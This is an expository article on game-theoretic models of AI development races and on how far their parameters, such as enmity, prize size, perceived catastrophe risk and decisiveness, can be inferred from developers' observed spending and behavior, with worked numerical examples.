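# Estimating the Parameters of AI Race Models from Observed Behavior

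## AI race models and the quantities they need

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which several actors compete to develop a powerful form of artificial intelligence and each must decide how much safety to give up for speed. The actors are either states or companies that develop AI ("developers"). Economists had long studied patent races, and political scientists had studied arms races, before anyone modeled an AI race this way. Most AI race models add the possibility of a disaster that careless development makes more likely and that harms the losers as well as the winner. Researchers use these models to study when competition drives actors to take risks they would otherwise avoid, and whether a treaty, a merger or a disclosure rule would help.

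In AI race models, whether an actor cuts corners on safety depends on how likely it thinks it is to win, what it gains by winning, how much it minds a rival's victory and how dangerous it believes the technology to be. Nobody observes these quantities directly, so an outsider has to either infer them from spending, hiring, release dates, public statements, surveys and experiments, or assume them. Most modelers have so far assumed them.

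### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the usual starting point. *AI & Society* published its model in 2016. The model describes a race among *n* teams. Each team has a capability *x*, a single number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety precautions *s* from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x − s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

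The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team switches its system on.

A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who builds the AI, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success no better than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside the possibility that a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success.

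Each team's capability is an independent random draw from a uniform distribution between 0 and a ceiling *µ*, which sets how much capability matters in the race. Safety varies by at most one unit, so when *µ* is large, differences in capability matter far more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. When *µ* is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on how much each team skimps.

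### Two teams that know nothing

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, when organizations knew how much money and talent they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would succeed. The teams' predicted behavior is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

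In a symmetric equilibrium, two teams in identical positions choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. Suppose one team considers lowering its precautions by a small amount *ε*.

1. Its score rises by *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by about *ε/µ*.
2. Turning a loss into a win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, because the rival's AI would have worked with the same probability *s*. The expected gain is therefore *εse/µ*.
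3. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail. That costs *ε*/2.
4. The team stops adjusting when gain and cost are equal, so *se/µ* = 1/2, which gives *s* = *µ*/(2*e*). If this comes out at 1 or more, both teams take full precautions.

The probability of disaster is then 1 − *µ*/(2*e*), or zero once *µ* reaches 2*e*. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the race ends in disaster half the time. Neither team gains by changing its precautions. If a team cuts them from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%, which adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 to its expected payoff. But disaster also becomes more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

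The formula gives these probabilities of disaster for other values:

| Weight of capability (*µ*) | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Risk rises steeply with enmity and falls steeply as capability counts for more. At *µ* = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to zero. The table has 50% in two places because the formula depends only on the ratio of *µ* to *e*, which illustrates why observed behavior may not be enough to determine each parameter. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that anyone could change *µ* much, since the technology largely fixes it. They saw more hope in lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

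### More teams and more information

With *n* teams, the same argument gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, five teams each take a fifth of the possible precautions, and the risk is 80%, compared with 50% for two teams. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

Adding teams lowers the danger, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Weak teams take the risks in this case, since strong ones expect to win without doing so, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more teams. At *µ* = 10 and full enmity, the formula gives a risk of 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

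*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model, in which an industry divides a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. It reaches the more familiar conclusion that competition increases risk. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, brings catastrophe once it arrives.

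Armstrong and colleagues' paper is best known for a result about information. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everyone's. Public knowledge is dangerous here because, in a close race, a leader that can see its rival just behind takes almost no precautions. If the leader's precautions exceeded its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to undercut them.

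Even in this model, the safety ranking depends on the parameters. Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability has little weight. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.4, the risk is 73% under public knowledge and 82% under private knowledge.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the result further by changing the rule for who wins. Armstrong and colleagues hand victory to the highest score with certainty. Research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues use a contest function, a formula that turns the actors' positions into chances of winning. Theirs is the logistic one. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

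1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0, the outcome is a coin toss whatever anyone does. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning at *m* = 1, 73% at *m* = 5 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the older one.

Learning about a rival can now either reduce or increase risk. If states discover that they are far apart, the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader sees little need to. If they discover that they are nearly level, they cut safety to get ahead. Which effect dominates depends on decisiveness. In a worked example with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge below about *m* = 6 and more dangerous above it. When a small lead no longer guarantees victory, cutting safety helps less, and states that can see each other's capabilities respond to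 this faster than states that cannot. The older finding still holds in part, in that ignorance of all capabilities, including one's own, is at least as safe as private knowledge.

Both papers treat the race as a single decision, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously. Safety research advances at its own steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is low enough, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. If it is high, restraint is the only equilibrium, and for values in between either can happen. Secrecy is harmful in this model because a firm whose new capabilities stay hidden for a time can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a tacit truce more attractive. Across this literature, whether information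 raises or lowers the risk depends on decisiveness, on enmity and on whether actors can respond to what they learn.

### A race in many rounds

A separate family of models comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who are doing well. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race between two teams over *W* development rounds, in each of which a team plays either safe or unsafe. Safe play costs *c* per round, while unsafe play costs nothing and moves the team *v* times as fast (*v* > 1). Each round, the teams share a benefit *b* from products made along the way, in proportion to their speed. The first team to finish wins a large prize *B*, which the teams split if they finish together.

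A team that plays unsafe faces two risks. An outsider may catch it in any round, and it then earns nothing from that round. It may also suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The probability of disaster is highest, at *p*, for a team that never plays safe, and half that for a team that plays safe half the time. In the main version of the model, the disaster harms only the team that took the risk, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model. However, Han and colleagues report that their results for short races don't change when the harm is shared.

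Each team follows one of three strategies: it always acts safely, always acts unsafely, or acts safely at first and then copies the rival's last move. Han and colleagues simulate 100 players who imitate the more successful among them, and look at which strategy prevails. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later had people play a version of the game.

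The main result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the prize *B* is 10,000, a safe team needs *W* = 100 rounds to finish, and an unsafe team works *v* = 1.5 times as fast. The per-round benefit is small enough to ignore. Two safe teams finish together and split the prize, so each earns 50 per round. An unsafe team facing a safe one finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, earning 150 per round, while the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams also finish in about 67 rounds, and each earns 75 per round. Each unsafe team's earnings are then multiplied by 1 − *p*.

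- Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when 50 exceeds 75(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 1/3.
- Safe play does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals when 50 + 0 exceeds (150 + 75)(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 7/9, or about 0.78.

When the probability of disaster is between 0.33 and 0.78, everyone would be better off if all teams played safe, but imitation spreads the unsafe strategy. In general, this range runs from 1 − 1/*v* to 1 − 1/(3*v*). If the race is very long, say a million rounds, the prize hardly matters compared with the steady income, and safe play prevails. Where disaster is unlikely, it prevails more than is good for society.

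Almost none of these numbers comes from observation. Han and colleagues set *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and *B* = 10,000, fix *v* at 1.5 in many of their runs, and choose how strongly players imitate success. They vary the probabilities of disaster and detection, and the length of the race, over wide ranges. They cite the lack of easy access to data on the AI race as a reason for modeling it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same game on networks of competitors, keeps the same values of *c*, *b* and *B*, and varies *v* from 1 to 5.

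The dilemma zone depends little on the size of the prize, *B*, which drops out of both thresholds so long as it is large relative to the length of the race. It depends a good deal on the speed advantage, *v*. At *v* = 3 the zone runs from 0.67 to 0.89, so a disaster probability, *p*, of 0.5 no longer calls for regulation, as it does at *v* = 1.5. Finding out whether real developers are in the dilemma zone would require measuring *v* and *p*, and the model does not show how to do that.

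Later modelers have been more explicit about where their inputs come from. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lists in a table which values he assumed and which he fitted to a target, and warns that they are not estimates of any developer's capabilities or of catastrophe risk. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the chance that a racing state causes a catastrophe at 15%, citing surveys of AI researchers. The surveys give the figure some empirical basis, but they covered researchers rather than the governments whose decisions the model describes.

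### What the models have to be told

The same seven quantities recur across these models under various names. Two of them, prize and enmity, are easy to run together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model they are literally the same number, because a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *e*, so that the gain from winning is *e*. What separates them is the unit. The prize is the difference between winning and losing safely, in dollars or some other measure of value. Enmity is that difference as a share of the distance between winning safely and disaster:

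*e* = (own safe win − rival's safe win) / (own safe win − disaster).

Suppose a developer values its own safe win at $100 billion, a rival's at $40 billion and a disaster at zero. Its prize is $60 billion and its enmity is 0.6. If it comes to see disaster as a loss of $100 billion, its enmity falls to 0.3, even though it still values a rival's safe win at $40 billion. Roussel and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the cost of catastrophe its own parameter, which may exceed the value of a safe win.

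Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity in this sense has two sources. One is hostility between the competitors. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is how much of an advantage the technology gives whoever gets it. Even bitter enemies will not risk much to be first with the next fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm.

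The models also differ in how safety sets a developer back. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of precaution lowers the developer's score by one unit. In Han and colleagues' game, a safe developer pays a fee and moves more slowly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "alignment tax" for the progress a developer gives up by testing whether its system behaves as intended.

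| Quantity | Meaning | Unit | Behavior that might bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | An actor's own estimate of its chance of finishing first | Probability, 0 to 1 | Staying in the race or leaving it; size of investments; willingness to merge |
| Prize | What the actor gains by winning, over and above losing safely | Dollars, or another measure of value | Spending on chips and staff; the valuations at which investors buy shares |
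| Enmity | How much worse a rival's safe win is than the actor's own | Share of the distance from a safe win to disaster; usually 0 to 1 | Sharing or withholding safety research; lawsuits; export controls; offers of cooperation |
| Perceived catastrophe risk | The probability the actor assigns to a disaster caused by the technology | Probability, over a stated period or for a stated system | Delayed releases; safety spending; warnings; answers to surveys |
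| Decisiveness | How strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning | Rise in the log-odds of winning per unit of lead, for example per month | Secrecy; urgency over small leads; expressed certainty about the technical path |
| Capability gap | The leader's advantage over a rival | Usually months | Release dates of comparable systems; test scores |
| Cost of safety | Speed or money given up for precautions | Months of delay, dollars or share of computing power | Length of testing before release; staff and computing power assigned to safety |

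Decisiveness, the capability gap and the cost of safety describe the technology and the field. They are hard to measure, and actors may misjudge them, but an observer with access to every laboratory could in principle work them out. Win probability, perceived catastrophe risk, prize and enmity are actors' states of mind, so an observer could not determine them by inspecting the hardware. Win probability and perceived catastrophe risk are forecasts. The prize and enmity are valuations, and two actors in the same position can hold different ones without either being mistaken.

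The distinction matters because actors choose according to what they believe. The two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 take half the possible precautions when they judge the danger correctly. Suppose both instead believe that an AI built with no precautions would cause disaster only half the time, when in truth it always would. Taking fewer precautions then seems less dangerous, and the same calculation as before leads both teams to take none, which makes disaster certain. An analyst who put the true risk into the model would predict the wrong behavior, and one who inferred the true risk from the teams' behavior would also be wrong.

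A player can also hold a belief that does not affect its decision to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a catastrophe that harms winner and loser equally, so it cancels out of the decision, and players race however large they think the catastrophe would be. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that in a large enough market, firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off.

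Attributing a state of mind to a company or a government is a simplification. Roussel and colleagues stress that decisions rest on perception, but they concede that they treat each nation as one rational actor, even though its policy results from the maneuvers of many people with their own aims. A government may have no single estimate of its chance of winning, so a model needs the estimate that would explain the government's choices.

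Past races show how wrong such estimates can be. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The United States also overestimated its rival in the missile race of the 1950s, another of Emery-Xu and colleagues' cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40.

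## What observed behavior can reveal in principle

A parameter is identified when, given the model, only one value of it fits the data. If two sets of parameters predict the same behavior, more data on that behavior will not tell them apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, for example, *µ* and *e* matter only through their ratio. The same problem arises when an observer tries to infer what actors hope to win from what they spend.

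### From spending to the prize

Suppose *N* actors compete for a prize worth *V* to each of them. Actor *i* spends *x*ᵢ, and its chance of winning is

*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ^*r* / (*x*₁^*r* + … + *x*_N^*r*).

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced the formula in 1980. Corchón's *The theory of contests* surveys its properties. The exponent *r* is the decisiveness of the contest. This formula depends on the ratio of two actors' spending, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula depends on the difference between two positions. An actor that spends twice as much as a rival is 2^*r* times as likely to win as that rival. At *r* = 1, an actor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each actor pays for its effort whether or not it wins, so its expected payoff is *p*ᵢ*V* − *x*ᵢ.

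Suppose an actor considers spending 1% more.

1. Its odds of winning rise by about *r* percent, which raises its chance of winning by about *rp*(1 − *p*) percentage points.
2. The extra chance is worth 1% of *rp*(1 − *p*)*V*.
3. The extra spending costs 1% of *x*.
4. The actor stops adjusting when gain and cost are equal, so *x* = *rp*(1 − *p*)*V*.
5. Identical actors each win with probability 1/*N*, which gives *x* = *rV*(*N* − 1)/*N*².

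Suppose an observer sees three actors spend $100 billion each. The formula becomes 100 = (2/9)*rV*, so *rV* is $450 billion. The observer learns only this product, not *r* or *V* separately. If *r* = 1, the prize is $450 billion, and if *r* = 0.5, it is $900 billion.

Beliefs about catastrophe add a third unknown. If every actor thinks there is a fixed 25% chance that a catastrophe will destroy the prize, winning is worth only 0.75*V* on average, and *V* must be $600 billion at *r* = 1 to explain the same spending. All of these combinations fit:

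| Decisiveness (*r*) | Perceived chance that a catastrophe destroys the prize | Prize that explains $100 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | $300 billion |
| 1 | 0% | $450 billion |
| 1 | 25% | $600 billion |
| 0.5 | 0% | $900 billion |
| 1 | 50% | $900 billion |
| 0.5 | 25% | $1,200 billion |

The observer also has to decide who is in the race. With five actors instead of three, the same spending of $100 billion each would imply a prize of $625 billion at *r* = 1. The prize is the difference between the value of winning and the value of losing, so an actor that expects $450 billion from winning and nothing from losing spends as much as one that expects $50 billion from winning and a loss of $400 billion if a rival wins.

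A weaker inference needs fewer assumptions. If an actor believes it has a one-in-three chance of winning and could drop out at no cost, it would not spend $100 billion unless the prize were worth at least $300 billion to it, whatever the value of *r*. But even this depends on what the actor believes about its chances. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that total spending can exceed the value of the prize when enough contestants overrate the effect of their own effort. The formula above shows why, if *p* is the chance the actor thinks it has. At *r* = 1, five actors who each believe they have a 50% chance of winning would each spend a quarter of the prize's value, for a total of 125%.

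Spending does not reveal how confident the actors are, either. At *r* = 1, three actors who each put their chance of winning at one in three each spend 2/9 of the prize, and so do three who each put it at two in three, because *p*(1 − *p*) is the same in both cases. The unconfident actor holds back because spending more is unlikely to make it win, and the confident one because it expects to win anyway.

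The contest formula is also an assumption. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review conditions under which a patent race is mathematically equivalent to it: the firms barely discount the future, each firm's chance of a breakthrough at any moment grows with *x*^*r* for *r* no greater than 1, and the prize is not too large. Actors may also fail to spend the optimal amount. People in laboratory contests often spend more than the equilibrium prediction, and *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several experiments in which the players together spent more than the prize was worth. If AI developers also overspent by half, the three who spend $100 billion each would be competing for a prize worth $300 billion at *r* = 1, not $450 billion. To get a single answer, a modeler therefore has to assume some of these values before fitting the rest, as Gan does.

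### Two actors who spend different amounts

Suppose actor A spends $120 billion and actor B spends $60 billion, with *r* = 1. If A judges its chances correctly, it expects a two-in-three chance of winning, and its spending implies a prize of $540 billion. B's lower spending has at least four explanations.

- **Stakes:** B would gain only $270 billion by winning.
- **Costs:** B also stands to gain $540 billion, but raising money is twice as expensive for it, so that each dollar it spends costs it two.
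- **Beliefs about winning:** B has the same stakes and costs as A, but believes its chance of winning is either about 13% or about 87%. Both beliefs lead it to spend $60 billion.
- **Beliefs about catastrophe:** B has the same stakes and costs, but thinks there is a 50% chance that a catastrophe will destroy the prize. A thinks there is none.

Estimates of how much each player values winning depend on whether the observer counts dollars or what the dollars buy. Corchón shows that in a two-player contest of this kind, dollar spending is proportional to stakes even if one player pays less for its inputs or has better odds for some other reason. If A and B value the prize equally but A buys chips at half the price, both spend the same amount and A gets twice as many chips. An observer who counts chips might wrongly conclude that A values winning more.

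Equal spending does not imply an equal race either. Suppose two actors spend $100 billion each at *r* = 1. They may be evenly matched and competing for a $400 billion prize. Or one may have a technical advantage that gives it a 75% chance of winning at equal spending, in which case the prize is $533 billion. With three actors, an advantage does make spending unequal. In one of Corchón's examples, the actors' chances at equal spending would be 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. In equilibrium, the weakest spends half as much as each of the others, and its chance falls to 14%.

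### Beliefs and preferences

These examples are cases of a general problem that the economist Charles Manski has raised for decades. In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), he argues that when people choose without knowing what will happen, their choices reflect both what they want and what they expect, and many combinations of the two lead to the same choice.

Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Experimenters had often found that proposers offer an even split, and took this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers proposers who want either as much money as possible for themselves or a fair outcome, and who hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $100 to divide, the six types make these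 offers:

| Belief about the responder | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts half the time even if offered nothing, and always accepts $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Never accepts nothing, and always accepts $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Never accepts nothing, and is certain to accept only if offered all $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer $50, and two of those four are selfish. An even offer therefore does not show that the proposer values fairness.

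Analysts usually get around this by assuming that people have rational expectations, meaning that they know the true probabilities. The analyst can then use those probabilities to solve for preferences. Manski considers this assumption implausible in most settings, because people forming expectations face the same problems of inference as the economists who study them. For example, labor economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so there is little reason to assume that every teenager knows. The assumption is even harder to defend for an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases from which anyone could learn the true probability.

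A wrong assumption about beliefs can also lead to a wrong conclusion about motives. In Manski's work on schooling, a researcher who wrongly assumes that students consider their own ability when predicting their earnings may conclude that they don't care about earnings. In the same way, if developers don't believe published estimates of catastrophe risk, an analyst who assumes they do may conclude that they are indifferent to catastrophe.

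Watching an actor make repeated choices doesn't remove the problem, because it adds the actor's patience to the unknowns. Suppose a developer could wait a year to raise the chance that its system works safely from 80% to 90%, but releases it now. It may discount next year's profits by more than 11%, it may be patient but believe that a year's work would raise the chance only to 82%, or it may fear a 15% chance that a rival takes the prize in the meantime. Econometricians have shown that whatever beliefs and discount rate the analyst assumes in a dynamic choice model of this kind, some set of payoffs reproduces the observed choices exactly.

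### What would separate them

An observer can learn more if something outside the race changes only one parameter. Suppose two equally matched actors spend $100 billion each, and let *q* be their estimate of the chance that a catastrophe destroys the prize. Each actor's spending equals *r*(1 − *q*)*V*/4, which has three unknowns, *r*, *q* and *V*.

Suppose a government promises the winner an additional contract worth $50 billion, which a catastrophe would destroy along with the original prize. Spending is proportional to the total prize, so if spending rises by 10%, the original prize must have been $500 billion. The observer now knows that *r*(1 − *q*) is 0.8. But *r* could be 1 with a perceived risk *q* of 20%, or 0.8 with no perceived risk.

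A change in costs can distinguish *r* = 1 from *r* = 0.8, provided that it affects only one actor. If chips double in price for both actors, each spends as much as before on half as many chips, and the observer learns nothing. If the price doubles for only one, that actor gets half as many chips as its rival for the same money. The race becomes lopsided, so both actors spend less. Their spending falls by 11% if *r* = 1 and by 7% if *r* = 0.8. A fall of 11% would therefore imply that *r* = 1 and that the perceived catastrophe risk is 20%.

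Real policies usually change more than one thing at once. An export control raises one side's costs, but it may also signal that a government takes the race more seriously, which changes the stakes. Jia and colleagues also warn that contestants track how they are doing and adjust their effort, so success affects effort as well as the other way around. They recommend instrumental variables, which are outside influences on effort that have no separate effect on who wins. They also point out that researchers seldom observe effort itself. Studies of war, for example, have used casualties or troop numbers instead, which miss morale and intelligence.

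News about danger is another possible outside change. If a report leads both actors to cut spending by 10%, and changes only their view of the risk, the perceived chance of keeping the prize has fallen by a tenth. Perceived risk could have risen from 0% to 10% or from 25% to 32.5%, so the observer needs to know the initial perceived risk to work out how much it rose. A frightening demonstration may also convince actors that the technology is more powerful than they thought, and so more worth winning.

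Manski proposes asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. He also suggests letting them give a range if they have no precise number in mind. If the three actors in the first example reported a perceived risk of between 10% and 40%, the prize would be between $500 billion and $750 billion at *r* = 1. Manski had in mind surveys on topics such as job loss and income, where respondents have little reason to mislead anyone, but an AI company has obvious reasons to distort its answer.

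When several parameter values fit the data equally well, a researcher can report all of them. *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (Maddux, Pagan and colleagues, 2022) does this for games in general. Its method looks for the payoffs under which each player's observed moves look least irrational, and returns every parameter value that does equally well. It can combine observations made under different outside conditions. It does not require the players to have reached an equilibrium, only that each change of action should roughly improve a player's position given what the others were doing. This suits an AI race better than assuming that every player has already settled on the best response to the others. The paper applies the method to the advertising rivalry between Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which, unlike the AI race, left a long record of spending.

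### Catastrophes that cancel out

Some beliefs do not affect behavior at all, such as beliefs about the size of the shared catastrophe in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states are each able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, and the system works safely with probability *π*. If it does, it produces a value *V*, of which the state that deployed second, the follower, receives a share *S*. If it fails, both states lose *D*. The payoffs are

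- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. Both payoffs include the same catastrophe term, so it cancels, and the state deploys once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But deployment has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region."

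Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the chance of safety is 80%, the follower gets nothing and a catastrophe would cost each state $1 trillion. Each state deploys once AGI is worth $125 billion, although doing so has a negative expected value until AGI is worth $375 billion. If a catastrophe would instead cost $10 trillion, each state still deploys at $125 billion, but the expected value is negative until AGI is worth $2,625 billion. An observer therefore cannot infer from early deployment how bad the state thinks a catastrophe would be.

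Deployment does reveal a little about how likely the state thinks a catastrophe is, because *π* remains in the threshold. A state that deploys when AGI is worth $300 billion must believe the chance of safety is at least one in three. If AGI is worth $1 trillion, the minimum is 10%, so the state could deploy even if it believed a catastrophe was 90% likely.

The cancellation requires a state to face the same expected loss whether it leads or follows. The two states can value the loss differently, since each compares only its own two positions. But the cancellation fails if a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by $100 billion, which covers the cost of deployment. The more such a state fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan calls this the "saviour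 premium" and notes that the leaders of several AI companies have justified their own participation in similar terms. A state that thinks its rival's system is safer waits longer the more it fears catastrophe.

Liability also prevents the cancellation. If the leader alone had to pay $500 billion after a failure, it would wait until AGI was worth $250 billion.

The assumption that matters most to an observer is that the rival is ready to deploy. If a state that waits is certain to be preempted, waiting offers no protection. Suppose instead that the rival has only a 50% chance of deploying, and that neither state gains or loses anything if it doesn't. Half of the expected catastrophe loss now counts against deploying, and the threshold rises from $125 billion to $250 billion. If the rival is certain not to deploy, the threshold is the full $375 billion. A state that rushes to deploy when it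 believes its rivals are far behind therefore reveals much more about its view of catastrophe than a state in a close race.

The meaning of an early deployment also depends on how the prize is shared. In the example, the suicide region disappears once the follower receives 40% of the value, because coming second is no longer so bad. An observer would therefore need to know what the state expected to receive if it came second.

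### Racing without expecting to gain

A company's investment in AGI does not show that it expects AGI to be good for it. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, achieving AGI has a negative expected value once the number of firms passes a cutoff, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026).

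A much simpler model reproduces the result. In this model, a safe win is worth $100 billion to a firm, a catastrophe costs it $400 billion whoever causes it, and a rival's safe win brings it nothing. Firms take less care when they face more competition, so the risk of catastrophe is 10% plus 2 percentage points for each firm in the race. Each firm is equally likely to win, and the cost of racing is negligible.

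With three firms, the risk is 16% and achieving AGI has an expected value of 84 − 64 = $20 billion. With five, the risk is 20% and the expected value is zero. With six, the risk is 22% and the expected value is 78 − 88 = −$10 billion.

If one of the six races, it has a one-in-six chance of being first, worth $13 billion after allowing for the risk, and an expected catastrophe loss of $88 billion, for a total of −$75 billion. If it drops out, the other five continue at a risk of 20%, and its total is −$80 billion. So it races, but an observer could conclude at most that it prefers racing to dropping out while the others race.

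The conclusion depends on how much the firm thinks its own participation adds to the danger. If each firm added 4 percentage points and the risk with six firms were still 22%, dropping out would lower the risk to 18% and the firm's expected loss to $72 billion, so it would drop out. It would also drop out if it believed this would persuade the others to stop. Racing at an expected loss therefore implies that a firm thinks it has little influence over the outcome.

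The size of the firm's own loss matters too. If it could lose only $100 billion in a catastrophe, achieving AGI in the six-firm market would have an expected value of +$56 billion. Two firms in the same market could therefore make the same investments and be on opposite sides of the cutoff.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' full model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer in small markets and more dangerous in large ones. An observer who could measure safety might therefore be able to tell whether the market is small or large by watching how safety changes as firms grow richer. Support for regulation is a less reliable sign. A firm that races at an expected loss would welcome limits on everyone, but Bueno de Mesquita notes that firms may support common rules simply because they reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

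### Several equilibria and mistaken views of rivals

Even an observer who knew every payoff might be unable to predict behavior, because some games have more than one equilibrium. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two players decide whether to race before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

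Suppose each player gets 10 if both hold back and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10, plus 4 for being first, minus the expected loss from misalignment, and the other gets 0. If that loss is 2, racing alone yields 12, so each player races whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 6, racing alone yields 8, which is less than the 10 from joint restraint. Each player then does best by matching the other's choice.

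An observer who sees both players race cannot tell which game they are in. In the second game, a player holds back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Two players who both prefer mutual restraint may therefore race because neither trusts the other. A loss of trust could start a race even if the prize and the perceived risk stayed the same, but an analyst who assumed a single equilibrium would attribute the race to a change in one of them. Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same ambiguity at intermediate levels of danger.

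Players may also be wrong about the game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller than advocates think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If the paper is right, a government that races may be acting on false beliefs.

An actor's mistakes about its rival's effort distort what an analyst infers from the actor's spending. Take a two-player contest with *r* = 1 and a prize of $400 billion. An actor whose rival spends $25 billion does best to spend $75 billion. If it wrongly believes that the rival is spending $100 billion, it spends $100 billion. An analyst who knew the rival's true spending, and assumed that the actor knew it too, would infer a prize of $625 billion. The American reaction to the supposed missile gap followed this pattern of overestimating a rival and spending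 more in response.

But overestimating a rival can also reduce spending. If the rival spends $100 billion and the actor thinks it spends $200 billion, the actor cuts its own spending to about $83 billion, because it considers itself too far behind for extra money to help much. An observer would then underestimate the prize. Such errors may be common before AGI exists, when nobody can be sure how close anyone is to building it. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether that ambiguous period is more dangerous than the race itself.

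### Whose belief is it?

All of these calculations assume that a company or state has a single set of beliefs, which can mislead an observer when the people inside it disagree. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Tan cites the resignations of safety researchers at OpenAI as evidence that AI laboratories were giving up safety for speed.

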